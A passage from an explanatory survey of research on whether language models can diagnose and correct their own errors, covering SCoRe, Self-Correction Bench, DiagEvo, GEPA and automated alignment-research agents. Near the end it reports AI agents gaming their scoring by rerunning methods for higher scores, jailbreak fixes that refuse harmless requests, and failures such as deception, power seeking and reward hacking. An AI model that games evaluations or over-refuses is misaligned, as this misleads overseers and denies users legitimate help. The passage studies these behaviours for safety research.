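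Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no study had shown that prompting alone gets models to correct their own errors on general tasks. Prompting did work on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples.

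### When a second attempt helps

A second attempt can make a right answer wrong, so it raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could correct its own answers to 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model first got 263 right (52.6%). The researchers then told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. It fixed 23 wrong answers but changed 79 right ones to wrong, which left 207 right (41.4%).

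This shows why using the correct answers to choose what to revise is a serious flaw. If the model had been kept from revising its 263 right answers, it would have ended with 286 right, or 57.2%, and seemed to gain 4.6 points instead of losing 11.2.

Write a for the share of answers that are right at first, r for the share of wrong answers that the second attempt repairs, and s for the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

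change = (1 − a) · r − a · s

This is positive only if a is less than r/(r + s). Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 problems at two starting accuracies.

| Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 690 |
| 900 | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 885 |

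The second attempt adds 90 right answers in the first case and loses 15 in the second, although the model is equally good at revising in both. At these rates, revising stops helping once the first attempt is right about 86% of the time. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose, so it has to be much more careful about what it changes.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the models and the methods that need no fine-tuning, correction raised accuracy by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, 7.2 on AQUA and 5.0 on MATH. Accuracy changed by less than three points on each of the other four datasets, including a fall of 1.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

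The gain on GPQA probably overstates what correction can do. Average accuracy before correction was only 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would score on GPQA in its usual four-option form. A first attempt this weak is easy to improve, as Kamoi and colleagues had warned. Some methods could also search the web during correction but not for the first answer.

On three of the datasets, Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones. With CoVe, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft, the rates were 40.8% and 7.5%, which they consider a good result. The gain in accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at first. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Claude started at 88.3% correct, so its rates of 52.1% and 6.7% imply a gain of 0.2 percentage points.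 The same calculation gives 0.2 points on AQUA and about 19 on GPQA, where Claude started at 32.3%.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured error detection and repair separately. Three models answered the same 500 GSM8K problems, and Li then tested them on the answers they had got wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers | Detected as wrong | Repaired after a request to check | Repaired with the model's own hint |
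|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

The two weaker models repaired 27% and 29% of their errors, while DeepSeek repaired 17%. Li calls this a paradox and suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than arithmetic mistakes.

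The evidence for this is thin. If DeepSeek had repaired three more answers, it would have matched GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which covers the rates of both other models. The models also had to repair different errors. DeepSeek's 30 errors are those left after it solved 94% of the problems, and some may be faults in the answer key, which checking would not repair. The explanation also relies on the models' own untested diagnoses of their errors as misreadings, faulty logic or arithmetic slips. A fairer test would give every model the same wrong solutions.

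Claude detected only 15 of its 148 errors but repaired 43. It may have solved the problems again correctly without detecting that its first answers were wrong. The detection scores are also hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would score 100%.

The best repair figures have the same gap. GPT-3.5 repaired 114 of its 168 errors with up to three rounds of checking and solving again, but it was not asked to revise its 332 right answers. If it had made 30% of those wrong, as Gemini did in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, it would have lost about 100 right answers, for a net gain of only about 14 out of 500.

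The hints in the last column were the models' own guesses about where the error was. According to Li's summary, the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired more errors with a hint (eight) than without one (five). The hints considerably harmed the other two models. This is compatible with the earlier result of Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location, which directs the model to the faulty step. A model given a wrong location revises a sound step and leaves the error in place.

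*LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek* (2025) concluded that models still could not reliably find the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

### The same error from the user and from the model

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. The model replies that this is wrong and that the answer is 2. In the other, the 3 appears at the start of the model's own answer, as if the model had just written it, and the model ends its answer without correcting the error.

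The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had made. Tsui summarises each model's results with a single number:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user made the error and 21% of the time when it made the error itself has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

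One counterfactual test changes only where an error appears in the conversation, keeping the error and the question the same. In the cases where moving the error led the model to correct it, the model can't have lacked the knowledge to do so.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the fault to the fine-tuning data. The typical example in ordinary datasets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However". Examples written by reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, often with checks and changes of course, typically contain between 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, but two of the three test sets consist of mathematics problems, so the model must have learned a general habit rather than how to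 solve the problems.

In two models, Tsui also compared the activations when the error was the user's with those when it was the model's own. Shifting the activations towards the user-error state while the model processed its own error made both models correct more of their errors. A random shift of the same size generally had little effect, which suggests that the direction of the shift mattered. But "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

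When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer for the rest, so the 64.5% figure doesn't mean that models could fix two thirds of their everyday errors. All the benchmark's questions contain an error, so it also doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

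### What reasoning models have changed

The early finding that models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback no longer holds for reasoning models. Tsui found that their blind spot, the gap between how often they correct a user's errors and how often they correct their own, was small, and sometimes they corrected their own slightly more often. Qwen3-14B can run with or without long reasoning, using the same weights. After an error in its own answer, it recovered 11.7% of the time without long reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without long reasoning to 86.8%.

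One exception is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 600,000 examples of a reasoning model's working. It still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, but almost none on the solutions with real errors.

Asking a reasoning model to check a finished answer still adds little. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on reasoning steps written by one. They suggest that it already checks its work before answering. Its high initial accuracy would limit the gain anyway, since there are fewer errors to fix. Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the strongest current systems.

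### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar and colleagues showed how a model can learn from its own attempts to correct itself. Their method, SCoRe, doesn't need a stronger model. It uses a program to check final answers only during training. In the tests, the instruction before the second attempt doesn't indicate whether the first was right.

The researchers first tried collecting good corrections and training the model to imitate them. They used two methods. STaR keeps only the cases in which the model's second attempt fixed its first, while Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. All figures in the table are percentages of the same 500 MATH problems.

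| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

In every STaR example, the first answer is wrong and the second is right. Because no example leaves an answer unchanged, the model trained on them changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples with two right answers had the opposite effect, and Pair-SFT then neither corrected any wrong answers nor made any right answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then change little or nothing.

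Imitation has another problem, known as distribution shift. The examples contain the errors of the model that wrote them, but training changes the model, and its errors change too. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same happened with programs. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own programs, its second attempts were worse than its first.

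### How SCoRe trains the second attempt

Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift because the model practises on the errors it currently makes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems either by correcting its first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

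SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage improves the second attempt while holding the first one still. It looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempts ‖ the original model's first attempts)

The reward r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL penalty keeps the first attempts, including their errors, close to those of the original model. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to make useful changes in the second.

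The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

average of r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

It also includes a mild KL penalty on both attempts. The number α sets the size of the bonus, and Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1. With α = 2, the rewards are as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
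| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model now earns three points less for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for leaving it alone. But in the same table, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first attempt wrong and then fixing it. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where the first attempt was right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

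After both stages, the model solved 300 of the 500 problems on its first attempt. On its second, it repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, for a total of 322. Kumar and colleagues present this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the second attempt had lost 11.2 points before training and gained 4.4 after it. Most of the improvement comes from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems it spoiled fell by 14.4 points, while the share it repaired rose by only 1.2, although it also had fewer errors left to repair.

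In a stricter comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once got 61.8% right, 2.6 points (13 problems) below SCoRe's second attempt. SCoRe would have ended at 61.4% without the first stage and at 62.6% without the bonus. The results were stronger for programming. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

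Two attempts take more computing than one, and Kamoi and colleagues had complained that few studies allowed for this. Kumar and colleagues allowed for it by comparing two ways of generating 32 solutions per problem. Having the model write all 32 independently and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Having it write 16, correct each one, and then taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Both methods used the same number of attempts, so the difference comes from revising earlier ones.

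None of this shows that the model finds the cause of its errors. SCoRe rewards only the final answers, and the model doesn't have to say which step was wrong. In one published example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 · 6 · 8 is divided by 7. On the first attempt, it multiplies the numbers to get 192 but gives the remainder as 1 instead of 3. On the second, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and gets 3. It doesn't mention the earlier error. It corrected the answer even though the instruction wrongly suggested that any error might be due to "lack of understanding of the question".

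### Checking every step

Several later methods train a model to correct itself as it works, without a separate instruction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* describes some of them. S3C-MATH inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to flag and fix them. SPOC uses reinforcement learning to make the model alternate between solving and checking. S²R starts with supervised training, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards both the final answer and the process that led to it.

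The same work introduces Self-Fix Step-DPO, which applies the DPO loss to single steps. Training again has two stages. In the first, the model sees a problem and some correct steps, and learns from about 10,000 preference pairs to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the steps it sees end with an incorrect one. The preferred continuation flags the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues without acknowledging the error.

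In the returns example, the model might write in its working that the customer ordered on 20 May, that this was before 1 March, and that she therefore has 30 days. The rejected continuation would be "She can return the shoes until 19 June." The preferred one would be "Wait, that's not right. May comes after March, so she has 14 days."

The second stage uses only 8,416 pairs, far fewer than the 100,000 or more in many earlier studies, and it depends heavily on the first stage. When the researchers skipped the first stage for one version of Qwen2-7B, the model scored 53.1% on MATH, slightly below its 53.9% before any of this training. Learning to announce corrections presumably helps little if the model can't tell good steps from bad ones.

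Using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the researchers also compared their method with S²R and with LEMMA, which imitates corrections. "Wrong steps flagged" is the share of wrong steps that the model marked as wrong.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 86.2% | not given |
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 83.3% | 49.9% |
| S²R | 48.7% | 84.4% | 54.6% |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 51.0% | 86.7% | 33.2% |
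| Self-Fix Step-DPO with reasons | 51.7% | 87.1% | 35.9% |

LEMMA and S²R flagged the most wrong steps but still scored below the untrained model. The researchers suggest that these methods make a model correct itself too often, which could lower its score if it spoils more right steps than it repairs wrong ones. Confirming this would require the number of right steps each model flagged, which is missing from the table. The researchers also report a "self-correction rate", but they define it as the share of self-corrected solutions that are right and then discuss it as how often a model corrects itself, so it can't settle the question. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the methods, so it would be worth repeating independently.

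### Do written reasons help?

Self-Fix Step-DPO comes in two versions, which can be compared to test whether a model learns more when a correction comes with a reason. Both versions flag the wrong step and give the corrected one. The second also includes GPT-4o's explanation of why the step is wrong, placed between the flag and the corrected step.

The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average gains over the original models, in percentage points. The first row is calculated from their results for each model.

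| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Both stages, without reasons | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Both stages, with reasons | 1.36 | 0.87 |

Including reasons raised accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on MATH, or roughly 12 of its 5,000 test questions, and by less than a fifth of a point on GSM8K, or two to three of its 1,319. The researchers see this as evidence that reasons help a model locate and repair errors. They tested statistical significance only against the first stage alone, not between the versions with and without reasons.

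The effect may still be real. Including two further test sets, the version with reasons did better in 18 of 28 comparisons and worse in 7. But these comparisons aren't independent, since each model appears in four of them. The explanations also come from a stronger model and make the examples longer, and either could help regardless of what the explanations say. A suitable control would use GPT-4o explanations of the same length that give the wrong cause, such as an error in a different part of the step. If that version did as well, the content of the reasons would not matter.

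Reasons made a larger difference in work by Ye and Benton, who found that a judge trained on an expert's scores became much less robust without the expert's written reasoning. A judge of short stories learns little from a bare score, whereas a corrected step in a mathematics problem often makes the reason obvious. For example, the explanation "May comes after March" adds little that a model couldn't work out from the corrected line.

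After training with reasons, a version of the model that had been stuck at 250% on the caretaker problem generated its own reasons for the error. It first gave the multiplication by 100 as the reason, though that step was correct, and got 250% again. It gave the same reason once more before recognizing that the caretaker had five days and reaching 50%. It kept looking for the error only because 250% was impossible. The shop's chatbot would have no similar sign of an error, because 30 days is a plausible return period.

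## Diagnosing a weakness and training on it

A model that gives a plausible wrong answer may answer differently when it tries again. If the shop's chatbot answers 14 days in eight attempts and 30 days in four, at least four of the answers are wrong, and the point where the two kinds of attempt diverge may show why. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to choose what a model practises next. Its method, DiagEvo, identifies the skill that the failed attempt lacked and generates new questions that require it, whereas SCoRe tries to repair the failed answer.

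DiagEvo is a form of self-play, in which one model, the challenger, writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. Some earlier self-play methods chose questions mainly by difficulty. But many questions of the right difficulty can expose the same weakness, and their difficulty doesn't show what that weakness is.

### From two attempts to a named cause

Each round of DiagEvo goes through these stages:

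1. The challenger writes mathematics questions. In the first round it writes whatever it likes, and in later rounds many of its prompts name a weakness to target.
2. The solver answers each question 12 times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer.
3. A filter keeps the question if the most common answer got between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up.
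4. The solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more probable. An answer earns +1 if it matches the reference and −1 if it doesn't.
5. A separate model, the diagnostician, compares each failed attempt with a stored attempt that reached the reference answer, and looks for the earliest step at which their reasoning differs.
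6. The diagnostician matches this difference to a known cause or describes a new one.

A vote of 7 to 4 to 1 passes the filter because the leading answer has 58% of the votes and 1.75 times as many as the runner-up. A vote of 5 to 4 to 3 doesn't because a few more attempts could easily change the winner.

No one supplies correct answers, so a "failed" attempt is one that disagreed with the majority. Under its instructions, the diagnostician must allow that the reference may be wrong and must not solve the problem again. It has to describe the missing skill in 10 to 20 words, without the question's numbers or details, so that the description can apply to other questions. If the attempts differ only by a copying error, it should report no cause.

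If the challenger wrote the question to target a known cause, the diagnostician first checks whether that cause explains the failure. Otherwise, a search finds stored causes with similar wording, and the diagnostician decides whether any of them is the same. Its instructions define two causes as the same if fixing one would also fix the other. The definition is sensible, but the diagnostician applies it by reading the descriptions, and no experiment tests whether fixing one cause also fixes the other.

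### Choosing the next questions

DiagEvo marks each cause as active or mastered and counts the failures under each active one. Write F for the current total and F₁ for the total after the first round. The share of questions that the challenger writes freely is then

free share = 1 / (1 + F/(k · F₁))

Wei and colleagues set k = 0.5, which makes a third of the questions free when F equals F₁ and half of them free when F has fallen to half of F₁. The rest target active causes in proportion to their failure counts, so a cause with 30 failures gets three times as many questions as one with 10.

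A cause counts as mastered when the most common answer to each question targeting it gets, on average, at least 70% of the votes. The challenger then stops targeting that cause directly but may combine it with an active cause from the same area. New failures make the mastered cause active again.

In one example, the solver was given log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Two attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one included the check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnostician recorded a failure to check solutions against the original restrictions. A later question was to find the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring gives 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation. An early version of the solver accepted both and answered 1, while a later version rejected −2 and answered 3. Average agreement on questions targeting this weakness rose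 from 48.2% to 75.0% over three rounds.

### Accuracy with and without the diagnosis

Wei and colleagues compared DiagEvo with five other self-play methods. R-Zero and Absolute Zero need no outside material, while SPICE, R-Few and DARC use documents or human-written examples. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and four general ones, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the solver.

| Method | Mathematics | General |
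|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 63.4% | 33.2% |
| Absolute Zero | 66.4% | 35.9% |
| R-Zero | 67.8% | 36.2% |
| SPICE | 67.9% | 36.5% |
| R-Few | 69.7% | 36.9% |
| DARC | 71.1% | 37.8% |
| DiagEvo | 72.3% | 38.8% |

DiagEvo also had the highest overall average with the two other solvers, Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-8B. Wei and colleagues took the figures for every competing method except R-Zero from the DARC paper, but their own runs of R-Zero and the untrained models came within half a point of that paper's averages. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter model raised the mathematics average by only one point, so naming these weaknesses doesn't seem to require a very capable model.

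They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| Free questions only | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1% | 37.6% |
| Causes never become mastered | 70.1% | 37.1% |
| No combining of causes | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Causes combined at random | 71.3% | 37.9% |

The version with only free questions removes the diagnosis but keeps the same filter and, like the full method, trains for seven rounds. The table reports each version at the round that scored best on a separate validation set, which was the third for free questions and the fifth for the full method. By the fifth round, the version without diagnosis had fallen to 69.0%, 3.3 points behind the full method.

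The number of rounds was therefore equal, but the amount of practice may have differed. Wei and colleagues did not measure how many questions passed the filter, and each round allowed "up to" 12 training steps. If fewer free questions passed, the solver had less to practise on.

Even with equal practice, this comparison wouldn't show that the diagnoses were right. The challenger writes free questions from the same short instruction every time, while a targeted prompt gives it something specific to write about. Any list of common mathematical mistakes might help in the same way. Without the diagnoses, the average question grew from 46 words to 169 over the rounds, while with them it stayed near 73. A good control would give the challenger causes taken from a different solver's failures, or the right causes with their counts shuffled, and keep the number of practice questions the same. Wei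 and colleagues didn't run such a control. Their closest test combined causes at random, but the main cause in each question was still one the diagnostician had found.

Targeted questions alone beat free questions alone by only 0.6 points. Most of the advantage came from mixing the two, perhaps because free questions reveal weaknesses that the diagnostician hasn't yet recorded.

### Revising the prompt instead of the weights

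A poor instruction may be the cause of a failure. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. It runs a system on a few tasks and collects the system's reasoning, tool use and scores, along with any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message. Preference pairs leave out this kind of written feedback. A language model reads the record, works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new prompt. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it unless the score improves.

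Prompts that improve the score join a pool, and GEPA chooses the next one to revise from those that do best on at least one validation task. If it always revised the prompt with the highest average score, the search could get stuck, because small changes to that prompt may not improve it. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this on four tasks, the average gain fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. Both versions had a model read the failures in the same way, so about half of the gain depended on how GEPA chose which prompt to revise.

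The next table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. An attempt is one run of the system on one task. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
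| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher on average with about a sixth of the attempts. The headline claim of "up to 35x fewer" attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts.

Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which require the system to find information in several documents. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA's average lead is under one point, and on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, GRPO scored six points higher. The starting prompts help explain this difference. The prompt for the second search in HotpotQA was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. In one revision, GEPA added instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rewording the original question. It is easy to add a missing explanation to a prompt, but a better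 prompt probably helps less when the model is weak at competition mathematics.

Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had produced from Qwen's failures. These raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts based on its own failures. Much of what GEPA corrected therefore seems to have been a fault in the instructions rather than in Qwen.

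### Automated researchers and ten bad behaviours

DiagEvo and GEPA both follow a fixed procedure for acting on a diagnosis. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents much more freedom. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models.

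| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked plainly |
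| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It could use any training method, build its own data, or change the model's activations. It could not use benchmark questions, write the training answers itself, or copy them from a larger model. Another copy of Claude checked the code before each run.

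A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven improvement. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another gives 20%, and no progress on any one benchmark gives an overall score of zero. Each method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

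For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one model generates conversations to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst instance from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

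Anthropic's claim that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

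The humans never saw a result, though, and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score. The researchers do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

### Diagnosis or trial and error?

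Before training with each method, the agent had to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises and why the method should help, and it could not edit the paper after seeing the result. But methods were kept or dropped based on their scores, so the successful fixes came from written diagnoses followed by a great deal of trial and error. The study doesn't establish whether the diagnoses were correct, because no experiment tested them.

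Several results suggest that the gains came mostly from the trials. The agents tended to settle on whatever technique dominated the literature, and 95% of the methods for power seeking used preference optimization. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they changed techniques partway through because another one was scoring better. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups reached similar scores. The difference would probably have been larger if the starting diagnosis had mattered a lot, although the agents in both groups had read the same kind of literature survey.

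The work on deception gives the clearest comparison, because the best human idea and the best agent method share a diagnosis. Both attribute the false answers to pressure in the prompt, since the target model, Gemma-2-2B, answers correctly when asked plainly. The human proposal cites a counterfactual test of this diagnosis. When other researchers copied the model's activations from a plain prompt into its processing of a pressured one, its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%.

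Both proposals then train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. To answer both correctly, the model has to respond to whether the statement is true and can't just learn to contradict anything added to the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommended varying one feature at a time in preference data. So a well-supported diagnosis was available to both the agents and the humans, and much of the difference in their results probably came from details that only the agents could test.

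The training method can also matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, agents that could only train the model to imitate examples closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create any examples within the rules. When they could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. With no such limits, they closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

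### When practice reinforces a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis does the most damage when the model that made the error also supplies the standard for judging it. This can happen in DiagEvo. Suppose 7 of the solver's 12 attempts at √(x + 6) = x forget to check the solutions and answer 1, while 4 answer 3 and one gives something else. The question passes the filter with 1 as the reference answer. Training then penalises the correct answer, 3, and the diagnostician compares a careful attempt with a careless one that it treats as correct. It might record that the solver "rejects valid solutions after unnecessary checks".

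The challenger would then write more questions aimed at this supposed weakness. As the solver stopped checking its solutions, its answers would agree more often, and DiagEvo would mark the weakness as mastered once agreement reached 70%. All the measurements inside the loop would improve while the solver got worse. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most attempts can pass the filter.

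Wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 generated questions in each round. With freely generated questions and only the 25–75% rule, the majority answer was right 83% of the time after the first round and 65% after the fifth. With the diagnoses and the full filter, it was right 75% of the time after the fifth round, so the diagnoses seem to have slowed the decline. The share of wrong answers could be higher among the questions used for training, because the filter removes the questions on which the solver's answers agree most, and those are probably the ones it most often gets right.

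Wei and colleagues chose the best round using 600 questions with known answers from outside the loop, which limits the overall damage. This safeguard wouldn't necessarily reveal that the solver had got worse at checking solutions if the solver had improved at everything else.

GEPA and the automated researchers are less exposed to this problem because their scores don't depend on a vote by the model they are trying to improve. A wrong diagnosis usually produces a prompt or training method that scores badly, and the search discards it. But this protection depends on the quality of the score. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. With jailbreaks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed an average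 of 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't. Only a separate check on harmless requests ruled out the methods that refused too much.

Many problems in AI safety have no benchmark to catch such mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research on these problems could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had fixed a model when they hadn't. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this risk, so their results are only weak evidence of how well agents would diagnose a fault that nobody can yet measure.

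## Repairing failed agent runs by replaying them

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. A run on one task can take more than a hundred steps, and a single bad step can spoil everything after it. To repair a failed run, someone has to find a step where a different action would have led to success.

Agent runs suit the counterfactual test because a program can often restore the software to its state before a given step. A tester can then change one action, let the agent continue, and see whether it succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this test into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. Most earlier benchmarks compared a model's diagnosis with a label, which is the weakest of the three grades of evidence.

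### What the labels measure

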